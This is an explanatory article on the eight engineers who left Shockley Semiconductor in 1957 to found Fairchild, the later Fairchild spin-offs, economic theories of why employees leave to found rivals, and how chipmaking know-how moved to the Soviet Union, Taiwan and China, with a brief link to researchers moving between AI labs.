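# The "Traitorous Eight" and Spin-offs from AI Labs

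## The eight who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957

The "traitorous eight" were eight scientists and engineers who resigned from Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in Mountain View, California, in September 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor in neighbouring Palo Alto. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, later founded the chip maker Intel. The others were the physicists Jean Hoerni and Jay Last, the metallurgist Sheldon Roberts, the electronics engineer Victor Grinich, and the mechanical engineers Julius Blank and Eugene Kleiner. Fairchild was a spin-off, meaning a firm founded by people who leave another firm in the same industry (the parent firm), with or without its consent.

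The episode comes up in discussions of AI companies because their researchers also leave to join or found rivals. To Vima recounts that Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over concerns about safety and started Anthropic. In June 2026, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists his move among several that month.

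### Shockley's laboratory

A transistor is a small device made of a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity better than an insulator and worse than a metal. A weak signal at one contact controls a stronger current between two others, so the device can amplify a signal or work as a switch. Vacuum tubes had done both jobs before, but they ran hot and burned out. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain invented the first transistor in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. William Shockley, who led their research group, soon designed a better one, the junction transistor. The three shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics.

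By then Shockley had left Bell Labs. It had passed him over for promotion and he wanted to run a company, the historian Michael Riordan writes in *The Electrochemical Society Interface* (2007). He first asked Raytheon, then a large transistor maker, to guarantee $1 million over three years. Raytheon declined and Shockley walked out after a month, according to the journalist Don Hoefler in a 1971 series for the trade paper *Electronic News*. In September 1955 Shockley reached a deal with Arnold Beckman, the founder of the instrument maker Beckman Instruments. The company would pay for the laboratory and own it as a division, on condition that the laboratory's discoveries reached mass production within two years.

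Shockley hoped to bring his best Bell Labs colleagues with him, but they refused, so he recruited younger people. The future eight were between 26 and 33, six of them had doctorates, and only Noyce had done research on semiconductors. Last, who came straight from graduate school at MIT, said in a 2004 interview for the Science History Institute that people at Bell Labs had warned him about Shockley's reputation. He joined anyway, after Shockley solved a problem in Last's thesis on the spot. Last and the others later agreed that they would readily hire Shockley as a recruiter.

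### Management and the four-layer diode

The first grievance was how Shockley ran the company. He made everyone's salary known to the whole staff, recorded telephone calls, and sent his employees' reports to Bell Labs for checking. He discouraged them from sharing results. Hoerni spent his early months alone in an apartment down the road, working out charts of how impurities spread through silicon. Last told the Science History Institute that Shockley's wife sat in on some meetings and took notes on the staff's expressions. Shockley took a broken pin for an act of malice and demanded that the whole laboratory take lie-detector tests, which everyone refused. When Roberts pointed out that the pin had fallen off something, Shockley added him to the list of people he blamed, which already included Last and Hoerni.

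Most of this account comes from men who had a strong motive to justify leaving. But Shockley's former colleagues at Bell Labs had formed the same view of him before the laboratory existed. Last said he was Shockley's "fair-haired boy" until late 1956, and he always thought Shockley was brilliant.

The second grievance was technical. Shockley had chosen to work in silicon and to build devices by diffusion, and the industry later followed both choices. In diffusion, workers heat a silicon wafer in a furnace with traces of another element, whose atoms sink into the surface and form a thin layer with different electrical behaviour. A transistor needs three layers, alternating between silicon with surplus electrons (n-type) and silicon with a shortage of them (p-type). Shockley moved the laboratory's effort to the four-layer diode, a device with two terminals that switches on only when the voltage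 across it reaches a set level. He had conceived it at Bell Labs for telephone exchanges, where it could have replaced several components.

The diode was very hard to make because workers had to polish both faces of a wafer exactly parallel and diffuse impurities in from both sides at the same time. Any unevenness sent the impurities to unpredictable depths, so each diode switched at a different voltage. The staff who knew diffusion thought a three-layer transistor was difficult enough for a new company, and they could see customers for it. *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences in the Early History* (Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues, 2000), a comparison of four early chip makers, attributes Shockley's switch from the transistor to the diode to his dislike of developing other people's inventions. He had invented the diode himself, while the diffused transistor came from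 Bell Labs. According to the paper, he began the diode as a secret project with a few researchers and dropped the transistor altogether in 1957.

The engineer and historian Bo Lojek (2007), in *History of Semiconductor Engineering*, disputes that any such change took place. He argues from Shockley's papers that the laboratory never worked on ordinary transistors, and that Shockley and Beckman aimed at the diode from the beginning, with military research contracts to support it. The founding agreement, which Riordan quotes in *The Electrochemical Society Interface*, counts against this view because it lists "the development of automatic means for production of diffused-base transistors" among the new division's purposes. Moore also described the change of course to Holbrook in 1994. Lojek warns in his prologue that the book is a "personal story" and that his recollection "may be biased", though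 on this point he relies on documents more than memory.

He may still be partly right about timing. Jay Last joined in April 1956 and spent much of his time on faults in four-layer diodes, so the diode can hardly have been a surprise in 1957. The laboratory probably pursued both devices at first, before Shockley gave up the one his staff believed in.

### From complaint to resignation

In March 1957 Kleiner, whom Shockley trusted, asked for leave to visit an exhibition in Los Angeles. Instead, he flew to New York to look for investors. Blank, Grinich, Hoerni, Last, Moore and Roberts supported him.

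The seven appealed to Beckman that spring. Last remembered lunch at a German restaurant, more grumbling back at the laboratory, and Grinich telling the others to act or stop complaining. Nobody wanted to call Beckman, but Moore finally did, his voice quavering, and reached him that evening. On 29 May the group told Beckman to deal with Shockley or lose them. Moore proposed finding Shockley a professorship and putting a professional manager in charge.

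Accounts differ on what happened next. In Hoefler's version, Beckman was agreeable, but Shockley used his veto. The Computer History Museum's *1956* page on the laboratory says only that the eight asked Beckman for a new manager without success. Last, who was there, gave the fullest account. Over several dinners, Beckman seemed ready to back the group and curb Shockley. Then, at a Saturday morning meeting attended by Shockley and his wife, Beckman announced that Shockley would run the laboratory and that anyone who disliked it could leave. Last suspected that Jack Morton, a senior manager at Bell Labs, had persuaded Beckman to stand by a Nobel laureate, but he added that he "could be completely wrong in all this".

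Last's version explains how the other one could have arisen, since Beckman did lean towards the rebels for a time. Hoefler, writing fourteen years later, never explained how the head of a division could veto its owner's decision. Beckman's later remarks also suggest that he made the decision himself. He said that if he had known Shockley better, he would have said goodbye to him and kept the group. In June he did place a manager between Shockley and the staff, but the seven had already made up their minds.

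It is less clear when they did so. If Kleiner was seeking money in March, the group was already preparing to leave when it confronted Beckman. Last remembered the confrontation coming first. In his account, the seven met after the Saturday meeting, realised that together they had all the skills needed to make a transistor, and wondered whether some company would hire them as a team. Kleiner then wrote to Hayden, Stone, a New York brokerage with which his father had a connection. Both accounts could be true if Kleiner was only gauging interest in March and made a firm offer in the letter.

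The letter reached Arthur Rock, then a junior employee, who took it to his superior, Alfred "Bud" Coyle. The two flew out and told the group to start a company instead of trying to get hired. None of the seven had considered it. Venture capital barely existed as a business, and Last said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jay Last* (2007) that the idea was "completely foreign to us".

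Rock and Coyle set out to find a backer. The group listed 20 or 30 companies, and all of them said no. Several came close to agreeing, but their lawyers stopped the deal because they feared a claim over stolen trade secrets. Rock and Coyle then found Sherman Fairchild, an inventor who had inherited a large block of IBM stock and whose New York company, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, made aerial cameras. Last thought Fairchild's wealth and independence allowed a looser deal than lawyers at other companies would have accepted. Fairchild's deputy, Richard Hodgson, did the paperwork in a few weeks and told Last that he would lose his own job if the young men did not know what they were doing.

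The group still lacked Noyce. He had stood by Shockley and tried to make peace. Last distrusted him because Last had once told him in confidence about his troubles with Shockley, and within five minutes Shockley came storming out to ask about it. Roberts telephoned Noyce at about two in the morning and talked him into coming to a meeting at eight o'clock. Last recalled that Noyce was enthusiastic once he joined. At a San Francisco hotel, Rock, Coyle and the eight all signed ten one-dollar bills, one for each man to keep, as a contract among themselves.

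The eight resigned on 18 September 1957. *Fairchild Semiconductor* (Laws, 2017) dates the signing of the company's founding papers to the following day. Beckman wrote that a black cloud would descend on the eight for their "unprofessional behavior". In *Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last* (Chemical Heritage Foundation, 2006), Moore looked through Last's old notebook and said he had forgotten how hard a position Beckman took at their final meeting.

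### The terms

The new company had 1,325 shares, divided as follows.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 100 | 7.5% |
| The eight together | 800 | 60.4% |
| Hayden, Stone | 225 | 17.0% |
| Held in reserve | 300 | 22.6% |

The founders owned most of their company on paper, but Fairchild Camera controlled it. Fairchild Camera lent the venture $1.38 million, and the eight handed over the voting rights on their shares as security. They also gave Fairchild Camera an option to buy everyone out for a fixed $3 million. Jay Last remembered that the option ran for five years, and that the deal nearly fell through because the lawyers argued over who would own what was left of the company if the option lapsed. The arrangement was good for Fairchild Camera, which risked only its loan and could buy the company at the same price however well it did.

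Fairchild Camera exercised the option in 1959. The $3 million price comes to about $226,000 for each founder's 100 shares if divided among all 1,325 shares, or about $293,000 if the reserve shares did not count. Noyce later put his total capital gain from Fairchild at $240,000, according to Hoefler, and since the eight held equal stakes, the others presumably received about the same. Their starting salaries at Fairchild had been between $13,800 and $15,600 a year, so each man collected at least fifteen years' pay after about two years' work. Roberts had hoped to make enough to buy a house. But the sale made the eight employees again, and the gains from the company's further growth would go to Fairchild Camera.

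### What they took and what they left

The eight took mostly know-how with them, much of it unwritten. Ed Baldwin, whom they hired as Fairchild's first general manager, later said that they had also taken their laboratory notebooks, but Last denied it. "It was in our heads," he told the Science History Institute, adding that the basic ideas had come from Bell Labs anyway. Beckman had a detective investigate what they had taken.

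Last was an interested party, but the second half of his defence is well supported. Beckman had licensed AT&T's transistor patents, and Bell Labs sent Shockley its reports early. In December 1956 it sent him an unpublished paper by Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick on using a layer of silicon oxide as a stencil, so that impurities enter the silicon only through openings etched in the oxide. Shockley passed it round, and his technical staff initialled the routing slip. By the time the paper was published in September 1957, the month the eight left, they had known the method for most of a year. It later became central to making integrated circuits.

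They had also learned to build crystal growers and diffusion furnaces, which nobody could buy ready-made. Holbrook and colleagues add that Shockley's negative example taught the eight that they had to get a product to market. They still had much to work out, including how to attach leads, package the devices and make two of them alike. Last doubted that Shockley's laboratory had ever made two alike. Even so, Fairchild was selling transistors by the summer of 1958. Other Shockley staff soon followed, including David Allison, a diffusion specialist. Moore thought Allison would have been the ninth founder if he had not missed a meeting at Moore's house.

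Shockley went through the papers the eight had left behind and based patents on the ideas he thought important, with the laboratory as their owner. He brought the four-layer diode into regular production in 1960, but the company never made a profit, and that year Beckman sold it to Clevite, an Ohio firm. Shockley became a professor at Stanford. Clevite sold the business in 1964 to the conglomerate ITT, which later closed it. Holbrook and colleagues date the closure to 1967, Hoefler to mid-1968, and another account to 1969, when the staff refused to move to Florida.

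Nobody knows who coined the name. Hoefler attributed "the traitorous eight" to Shockley in 1971, and later writers have repeated this, including Nuttall in *Silicon Valley's founding fathers*, a *Financial Times* article for Fairchild's fiftieth anniversary. Shockley did call the departure a betrayal, but his widow, Emmy, said he never used the phrase. Last told the Computer History Museum that it came from "some newspaper guy" and that he first heard it at least ten or fifteen years after the event. Hoefler, whose series appeared in the fourteenth year after the departure, may have invented the name or printed one already in use in the industry.

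## Fairchild's spin-offs and why they formed

Fairchild Semiconductor did well from the beginning, and some of its employees then left to found rivals, as the eight had left Shockley. In 1958, its first full year, Fairchild had sales of more than $500,000, nearly all from a silicon transistor designed for an IBM computer aboard the B-70 bomber. By 1966 it held 13% of the semiconductor market.

### The planar process and the integrated circuit

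Tapping an early transistor's metal can with a pencil eraser was often enough to make the device fail. Riordan's *From Bell Labs to Silicon Valley* (2007) traces this fault to the standard manufacturing method of the time. Workers etched away the oxide stencil after using it, because engineers thought the used oxide was dirty. This exposed the junctions, the boundaries between n-type and p-type silicon. Loose specks inside the can then stuck to the junctions and ruined the transistor.

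Jean Hoerni proposed leaving the oxide in place as a permanent cover. He wrote the idea in his notebook on 1 December 1957, but Fairchild did not yet have the skills to carry it out, and he first made it work in March 1959. The method, which became known as the planar process, made transistors more reliable and let workers do every step, including attaching the leads, from one side of the wafer.

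Robert Noyce saw a further use for the oxide in January 1959. Manufacturers made many transistors on one wafer, cut them apart, and soldered them together with other parts to build a circuit. Noyce proposed connecting the parts during manufacture with aluminium strips laid over the oxide, which would insulate the strips from the silicon below. The result was an integrated circuit, or chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had conceived a similar circuit several months earlier, though his design joined the parts with separate wires. Historians usually credit both men. Jay Last's group needed nearly two years to turn Noyce's idea into a product, and Fairchild announced its first chips in March 1961.

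### The departures

Ed Baldwin, the general manager the eight had hired, was the first to leave. According to *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (Berlin, 2001), he left in 1959 with eight senior operations people to start a rival, Rheem Semiconductor.

Two more firms, Amelco and Signetics, followed in 1961. The economist Steven Klepper, who traced the origins of the leading spin-offs, attributes both to Fairchild's caution about the integrated circuit (*Silicon Valley*, 2007). Early chips performed worse than circuits built from separate parts, and selling them meant competing with customers who built such circuits themselves. Hoerni, Last and Eugene Kleiner were among those who went to Amelco, which the conglomerate Teledyne financed. Some of Fairchild's chip developers founded Signetics. The two firms' success persuaded Fairchild to take chips seriously, and by 1966 it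 had about 30% of the chip market.

The later departures had more to do with the owner, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, on the other side of the country. *Time* estimated in the mid-1960s that the semiconductor business earned 98% of the owner's profits, but Noyce complained that the owner "insisted on treating it as just another division". Charles Sporck, the head of manufacturing, was unhappy with his meagre stock options. In 1967 he left to run National Semiconductor, a struggling Connecticut firm that he rebuilt in California with several Fairchild managers. Fairchild Camera granted options on 5,300 shares in 1965, 73,400 in 1966 and 215,525 in 1967, but the increase came too late to keep Sporck.

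Noyce and Gordon Moore left in 1968 to found Intel. Moore's laboratory at Fairchild led the industry in research on metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) devices, which were slow and hard to make but let engineers pack many more transistors onto a chip. Fairchild could not get the devices into production. It once announced an MOS transistor and admitted three weeks later that it was still in the laboratory. The researchers worked in Palo Alto and the factory was in Mountain View. Relations between the two had been poor since at least 1960, when Kleiner reported that the Palo Alto staff were accusing the Mountain View staff of taking their paper and pencils.

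Fairchild Camera then hired Lester Hogan from Motorola, and about sixty other Motorola employees followed within two years. Hogan brought in new managers to run the semiconductor business. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, clashed with him and founded Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) in 1969 with $100,000.

### Counting the Fairchildren

Firms that descend from Fairchild are called Fairchildren, and counts of them vary widely because writers define descent differently. Klepper counted 24 chip makers up to 1986, assigning each new firm to the last employer of its first-listed founder. The Computer History Museum cites a 1986 family tree, published by the trade association SEMI, with 126 chip companies "traced directly to Fairchild". Klepper used the same genealogy and found only 24, so most of the 126 cannot be direct descendants in his sense. Zilog, for example, descends from Fairchild through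 Intel, which it came out of in 1974, so it is not one of the 24.

The museum also cites the research group Endeavor Insight, which in 2014 examined more than 130 publicly traded Bay Area technology companies and traced 92 of them to Fairchild's founders and employees.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 24 | Chip makers whose first-listed founder came straight from Fairchild, up to 1986 |
| 92 | Listed Bay Area technology companies with a traceable link, in 2014 |
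| 126 | Chip makers on the 1986 family tree, including later generations |
| "Hundreds" | Ventures of every kind over six generations, up to social media |

The 92 companies were worth about $2.1 trillion, and the museum calls Fairchild a "trillion dollar startup" on that basis. But when a company is linked to Fairchild through a chain of former employees across several firms, the link is very weak evidence of what Fairchild contributed to it. The count of 24 is much more useful for studying why people leave a firm to compete with it.

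### Klepper's data and the comparison with Detroit

Klepper started with a consulting firm's annual sales figures for the larger North American merchant producers, which sold chips to others instead of making them only for their own use. He established the origins of 92 of the 101 that had entered the industry by 1986. He then added smaller Silicon Valley spin-offs from the SEMI genealogy, for a total of 91 spin-offs from 27 parent firms. Fairchild had the most with 24, followed by National with nine and Intel with six.

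He divided the number of spin-offs by the firms' total years in production. Firms that ranked among the top 20 in at least one year had 73 spin-offs in 695 years, a rate of 0.105 a year, or about one per firm every ten years. The others had 18 in 510 years, a rate of 0.035. Fairchild accounts for much of the gap, but without its 24 spin-offs and 30 years, the top firms' rate is still about 0.074, twice that of the others.

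The top firms may have had more spin-offs because they were larger. They were on average more than ten times larger than the others, so they had fewer spin-offs for their size. Klepper replies that most founders were senior people, and a firm with ten times the staff does not have ten times as many senior people. He also found that 19 of the 73 spin-offs from top firms reached the top 20, compared with two of the 18 from other firms. The difference is not statistically significant, but both of those two had founders who had previously worked at a top firm.

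Fairchild was the only leading producer in Silicon Valley in 1966, when it had 13% of the market. By 1975 the region's leading producers had 38%, and the region as a whole had 43%. These shares reflect where companies were based, though much of the manufacturing took place elsewhere. Fairchild's own share fell to 9% in 1975 and 5% in 1985. The French oil services company Schlumberger bought Fairchild in 1979 and sold it in 1987 to National, the firm that Sporck had left to run twenty years earlier.

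Klepper thought that what many people regarded as a new kind of economy had already appeared in Detroit half a century earlier. None of the first 69 American car makers was in the Detroit area. Then Olds Motor Works began making cars there in 1901, and by 1905 it was the largest producer, with 26% of the market. Ransom Olds, who ran the company, lost a dispute with his main stockholder and left in 1904 to found Reo. Two years later the sales manager and the chief engineer left because the owners had withdrawn support for a smaller car the two men had designed. Olds had seven spin-offs in all and soon fell out of the top ranks, but by 1915 Detroit-area firms had 83% of the market.

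The comparison with Detroit matters because Detroit had no Stanford and no venture capital industry, and its firms became the model of hierarchical mass production. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994), which compares Silicon Valley with the Route 128 district near Boston, attributes much of Silicon Valley's success to regional culture. In Klepper's summary of her account, Silicon Valley's firms were specialised, had little hierarchy and worked as a network. A new firm could buy from its neighbours what it could not make, and skilled workers and ideas moved easily between firms.

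*The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper, 2009) sets out how the predictions of the two explanations differ. If a region helps the firms in it, every kind of firm should do better there. If success depends on the founders' experience at a good parent firm, only spin-offs should do better. Detroit's spin-offs outlived other car makers, while Detroit firms with other origins lasted about as long as similar firms elsewhere. Silicon Valley's network also can't explain how the industry cluster there began, since the area had at most 8% of American transistor makers up to 1960, when New York had around 40%.

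But Klepper's data don't rule out Saxenian's explanation. Firms in Silicon Valley had more spin-offs than firms of similar rank elsewhere, and he concedes that regional conditions may have encouraged people to leave. Culture could therefore help explain why so many people started companies, while experience at Fairchild could help explain why some of those companies did so well. *Spinoffs and the ascension of Silicon Valley* (Cheyre, Kowalski and Veloso, 2015) also found that the industry's move from the east coast coincided with a change in how firms made chips, which gave new firms a chance to compete.

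### The disagreement theory

Klepper and Thompson (2009) argue in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* that when a successful firm lets its best people take a good idea elsewhere, it is often because the firm doesn't think the idea is good. They compared leading spin-offs in cars, chips and lasers, and found that many founders had proposed their idea to their employer and left after the employer rejected it.

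In section IV they turn this into a model. A firm has some best strategy, θ, which nobody knows. If it chooses strategy x, it is worth

v = A − (θ − x)²

where A is its value with a perfect choice. Each manager estimates θ from imperfect evidence, and the firm adopts a weighted average of the estimates, with more weight for managers who have more influence. Let Δ be the gap between one manager's estimate and the firm's choice. That manager believes the firm is losing Δ² by not following the estimate. If k is the cost of organising a new firm, the manager leaves as soon as

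Δ² ≥ k.

As Klepper and Thompson acknowledge, this is a simplification, because a manager at the threshold would do better to wait and see whether the gap closes.

An invented example shows the same idea with simpler numbers. Suppose a project costs 40 and pays 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An employee gives it a 60% chance, so she expects it to pay 60, a profit of 20. Her manager gives it a 20% chance, expects it to pay 20, a loss of 20, and refuses. She leaves and looks for a backer. To expect to break even, anyone who puts up the whole 40 in return for the whole payoff must give the project at least a 40% chance. If setting up a company costs another 15, the required chance rises to 55%. She would still go ahead, but a colleague who put the chance at 50% would stay even though he too thought the manager was wrong, as presumably happens in most disagreements at work.

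It is hard to explain why the employee and the manager still disagree after talking. If they began with the same assumptions and shared everything they knew, each would treat the other's opinion as evidence, and their estimates would converge. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Thompson and Klepper, 2005), an earlier version of the theory, assumed that people give too much weight to their own views, but some of its predictions did not fit the data. In the 2009 version, one manager has better information than the others, but they do not realise it. They give that manager's opinion the same weight as anyone else's, so the disagreement can persist.

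The model reproduces several patterns in the data. Spin-offs at first become more common as a firm ages, because opinions take time to diverge, and then less common, as evidence accumulates and the managers come to agree on the answer. They also become more common after a takeover, which reduces the existing managers' influence. Good firms have more spin-offs because the well-informed manager improves the firm before leaving it.

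This doesn't show that dissenters are usually right. Klepper and Thompson assume that the dissenter starts with better information, and they say that the success of spin-offs is "virtually built into the model". The theory would work just as well if the dissenter were only overconfident. In the invented example, if the true chance of success were 30%, the manager would have been right to refuse and the backer would lose 10 on average. But three in ten such projects would still succeed, and people would remember those. The case studies have this problem because they cover leading spin-offs and rely partly on what the founders said. Of the 91 spin-offs in Klepper's chip data, only 21 reached the top 20.

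The theory also fits some departures better than others. Klepper lists reasons for 13 leading Silicon Valley spin-offs, beginning with Fairchild itself, and attributes five to strategic disagreements. Intel could reasonably count as a sixth, since its founders were frustrated over MOS. Most of the rest came from conflicts with management, often after a takeover or over stock options, and Zilog came from personal tensions. Sporck may have disagreed with Fairchild Camera about how to run a chip company, but he also wanted a share of the profits. Klepper and Thompson accept that no single motive explains every case.

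Broader data confirm that spin-offs do well, but don't establish why. *Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) used American patents to identify 63,561 firms that began patenting between 1981 and 1999. In 28% of them, at least one of the first inventors had already patented at another firm. About 36% of these spin-offs were still active at age 15, compared with 20% of the other new firms. The parent firms' innovation fell after the inventors left and took about five years to recover. This is good evidence that experience helps a new company, but the study also counts spin-offs whose inventors left on friendly terms.

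### Did the eight create Silicon Valley?

The eight relied heavily on technology from Bell Labs. Its owner, AT&T, faced antitrust pressure from the US government and responded by licensing its transistor patents freely and holding symposia to teach other firms how to use them. It also agreed not to sell transistors on the commercial market. Riordan credits Bell Labs with almost all the silicon technology behind the integrated circuit, with the planar process as the great exception. Even after the eight had their own company, they copied the structure of their first transistor from Bell Labs and benefited from its work on growing better oxide.

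They also had a customer that would pay for new and expensive devices. The US government bought all the integrated circuits made in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968, according to figures Berlin cites from the economist Richard Levin. Fairchild disliked working for the government directly, and Moore estimated that government contracts made up only about 5% of the laboratory's effort in 1962. But Fairchild sold to government contractors, and the makers of the Minuteman missile's computers pressed it to produce planar transistors and set very strict reliability standards. Without military buyers, Fairchild, Amelco and Signetics would have had almost nobody to sell chips to in their early years. This is much less true of Intel and AMD, which started when most chips already went to other customers.

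Licences and military orders explain why the United States had a chip industry, but not why so much of it ended up in one Californian county. Firms elsewhere could license the same patents and sell to the same buyers, and before Fairchild they made nearly all American semiconductors. The San Francisco peninsula had Stanford and some successful electronics companies, including Hewlett-Packard and Varian, and the Computer History Museum thinks they made the area a good place for Fairchild to grow. Moore gave them less importance in a 2004 essay with Kevin Davis, but he co-founded Fairchild and might be expected to credit the founders.

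The best case for the eight is therefore narrower. They built the region's first successful chip company, Fairchild, and in 1975 Fairchild and four of its descendants were the only Silicon Valley firms among the industry's ten largest. But it was Shockley who chose the location, by setting up his laboratory near where he grew up. Moore recalled that when Arthur Rock and Bud Coyle suggested starting a company, part of the appeal was that "we won't even have to move".

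## Chip War and how know-how moves with people

The economic historian Chris Miller retells the 1957 departure in *Chip War* (2022), a history of how countries have competed over semiconductors for military and economic power. Miller writes that Shockley had an eye for talent but was "an awful manager" who created a toxic atmosphere, so the eight left and founded Fairchild with money from an East Coast millionaire. He does not mention the quarrel over the four-layer diode in that passage. He calls Robert Noyce the leader of the eight, though Noyce was the last to join them.

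Miller notes that many people credit the eight with founding Silicon Valley. He concludes more narrowly that they and a similar group at Texas Instruments turned the transistor into chips, sold the chips to the military, and learned to make them in large numbers. He puts great weight on manufacturing. In the Carnegie Council's 2023 public talk *Chip War*, he said he had expected to write mainly about inventors but came to take the people who made their inventions viable just as seriously.

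One of the book's early examples is photolithography, the printing of patterns on a chip with light. Jay Lathrop and his assistant James Nall coated a block of germanium with photoresist, a Kodak chemical that changes when light hits it. They shone light through a pattern and an upside-down microscope, which shrank the image, and then washed away the photoresist the light had reached. Lathrop went to work for Texas Instruments in 1958. Noyce, who reasoned that "unless we could make it work, we did not have a company," hired Nall for Fairchild. The two rival firms each got the method by hiring one of the two men.

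### The Soviet policy of copying

The Soviet Union tried to get the same know-how mostly by taking the products. Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, put it under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months, according to a passage of *Chip War* reproduced by CPU Shack (2025).

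Soviet engineers could see from the finished chip what to make, but not how to make it. Production engineers at American firms knew how hot to heat a chemical and how long to expose the photoresist. *Chip War* describes this knowledge as specialised, rarely shared outside a company and often unwritten. Soviet exchange students could learn physics from Shockley at Stanford, but he could not teach them how Fairchild ran its production line. The Soviets also had two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring and fled the FBI. They helped persuade Soviet leaders to build Zelenograd, a closed city for microelectronics, but they had left the United States years before anyone there made a chip.

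The KGB later also stole manufacturing equipment. By the CIA's count, the Soviet Union acquired 900 Western machines for preparing materials and 800 for lithography and etching, but the machines broke down and needed spare parts. In 1959 the CIA estimated that the United States was two to four years ahead in transistors. In 1985 it found that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola microprocessors consistently came out five years late. About 25 years of copying had not closed the gap, though the two estimates cover different products and so don't prove that it grew.

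Besides the lack of unwritten know-how, Miller blames the Soviet chip industry's troubles on political meddling, dependence on military customers and a lack of foreign suppliers. He told Big Think that chipmaking needs enormous scale, which the American civilian market provided and the Soviet one did not. Copying also took time, and chip designs were out of date within a year.

In a review of *Chip War*, Flamm (2024) adds an explanation he thinks Miller neglects. The cost of each chip falls as a firm's total output grows, so early producers keep an advantage over later ones, and Western firms that tried to follow the leaders cheaply usually did badly too. This learning curve partly reflects know-how, since a factory's staff improve production by finding and fixing faults. But it means a country could hire the right people and still spend years catching up.

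Flamm also doubts that the Soviet failure was as complete as Miller suggests. The CIA mostly compared chips on commercial sale, which excluded prototypes and small military batches. In the mid-1980s the National Security Agency found Soviet keystroke recorders hidden in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. Some dated from the mid-1970s and reportedly contained chips as advanced as any of their time. Soviet engineers could apparently make very good chips in small numbers, so the Soviet case is much better evidence about the know-how of mass production than about that of design.

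### Morris Chang and Taiwan

Taiwan hired people who had the know-how, including Morris Chang. He joined Texas Instruments in 1958 and took over a production line for IBM transistors, almost none of which worked. He varied the temperature and pressure at which chemicals combined, step by step, until he found the settings that worked best. In the 1970s he proposed that the company build a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Texas Instruments rejected the idea and later passed him over for chief executive, as Miller recounted in *The great chip war and the challenge for global diplomacy*, a 2022 newspaper interview.

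In 1985 a Taiwanese minister, K. T. Li, offered to put Chang in charge of the island's chip industry. Two years later Chang founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The government provided 48% of the capital. The Dutch firm Philips contributed $58 million, its production technology and a licence to its intellectual property for a 27.5% stake. Wealthy Taiwanese supplied the remaining 24.5% at the government's request, one of them only after a call from the prime minister. Many of TSMC's top employees had worked in Silicon Valley, and most of its customers were American chip designers. Don Brooks, another former Texas Instruments executive, was its president from 1991 to 1997. Miller estimates that by 2023 the company made about 90% of the world's most advanced processors.

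Chang's story resembles the departures in Klepper and Thompson's theory, in which a firm rejects an idea and the person who proposed it takes it elsewhere. Arthur Rock found the eight a backer who let them stay on the San Francisco peninsula, so what they had learned from Shockley stayed there too, whereas Chang's backer was Taiwan's government, across the Pacific. The United States gained when engineers moved between neighbouring firms, but the same freedom to leave let Taiwan build the company that American chip designers now depend on.

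Miller thinks if Chang had become chief executive of Texas Instruments, TSMC might have stood for "Texas Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". This is possible, but Miller points out that American firms found design about as profitable as manufacturing and far cheaper to enter, so Chang might have struggled to persuade the company's shareholders to back a foundry. Flamm complains that the book never explains why nobody built a pure foundry in the United States first.

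Mainland China tried the same approach. Richard Chang, who had opened factories around the world for Texas Instruments, founded the chipmaker SMIC in Shanghai in 2000 with more than $1.5 billion from investors. Miller writes that Chang already had all the knowledge needed for a world-class factory. SMIC also relied on experienced foreign-trained staff to teach local engineers, under the slogan "one old staffer brings along two new ones". A later venture in Wuhan, HSMC, hired TSMC's former head of research and bought an advanced lithography machine. Its founders were swindlers who used the hire and the machine to raise more money.

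American firms also sold a good deal of their know-how abroad themselves, so employees are not to blame for everything that left. After Japanese competition nearly ruined them, Silicon Valley's memory-chip makers readily passed technology to South Korea, and Samsung sought to license a memory design from Micron, an Idaho firm short of cash. A ban on engineers joining foreign rivals would not have stopped such deals.

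### Non-competes and Silicon Valley

A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of them since the nineteenth century. Its Business and Professions Code, as Vanderbilt Law School quotes it, voids any contract that restrains someone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind".

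In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Gilson (1999) argued that this rule helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district near Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so an engineer there who wanted to join a rival might have to wait or change fields. An engineer in California could start at once, while his knowledge was still current. As engineers changed jobs, know-how would spread through the district, and new firms could hire experienced people.

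AnnaLee Saxenian had described the same contrast as cultural. Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny* quotes her view that most Silicon Valley firms "came to accept high turnover as a cost of business", while Data General, on Route 128, repeatedly sued competitors and former employees. Gilson suggested that the legal difference came first and shaped the culture. The history of California's noncompete ban supports him on this point. The state did not adopt the ban to help technology companies, so the chip industry's success cannot have caused it. A column published by Stanford Law School notes that the ban does not seem to have resulted from any reasoned debate about employee mobility.

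But the law can't explain why the industry started there, because California already had it when very few American transistor makers were in the Silicon Valley area. The Valley was also less tolerant of employees leaving for rivals than Saxenian's contrast suggests. Miller describes chipmakers who constantly sued each other and accused rivals of stealing employees and ideas.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2005), in *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley*, compared how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in Silicon Valley and in other computer clusters. Men in Silicon Valley moved more often than those in clusters outside California, but at similar rates to those in other Californian clusters. This points to a statewide cause rather than local culture alone, and the law is the obvious candidate.

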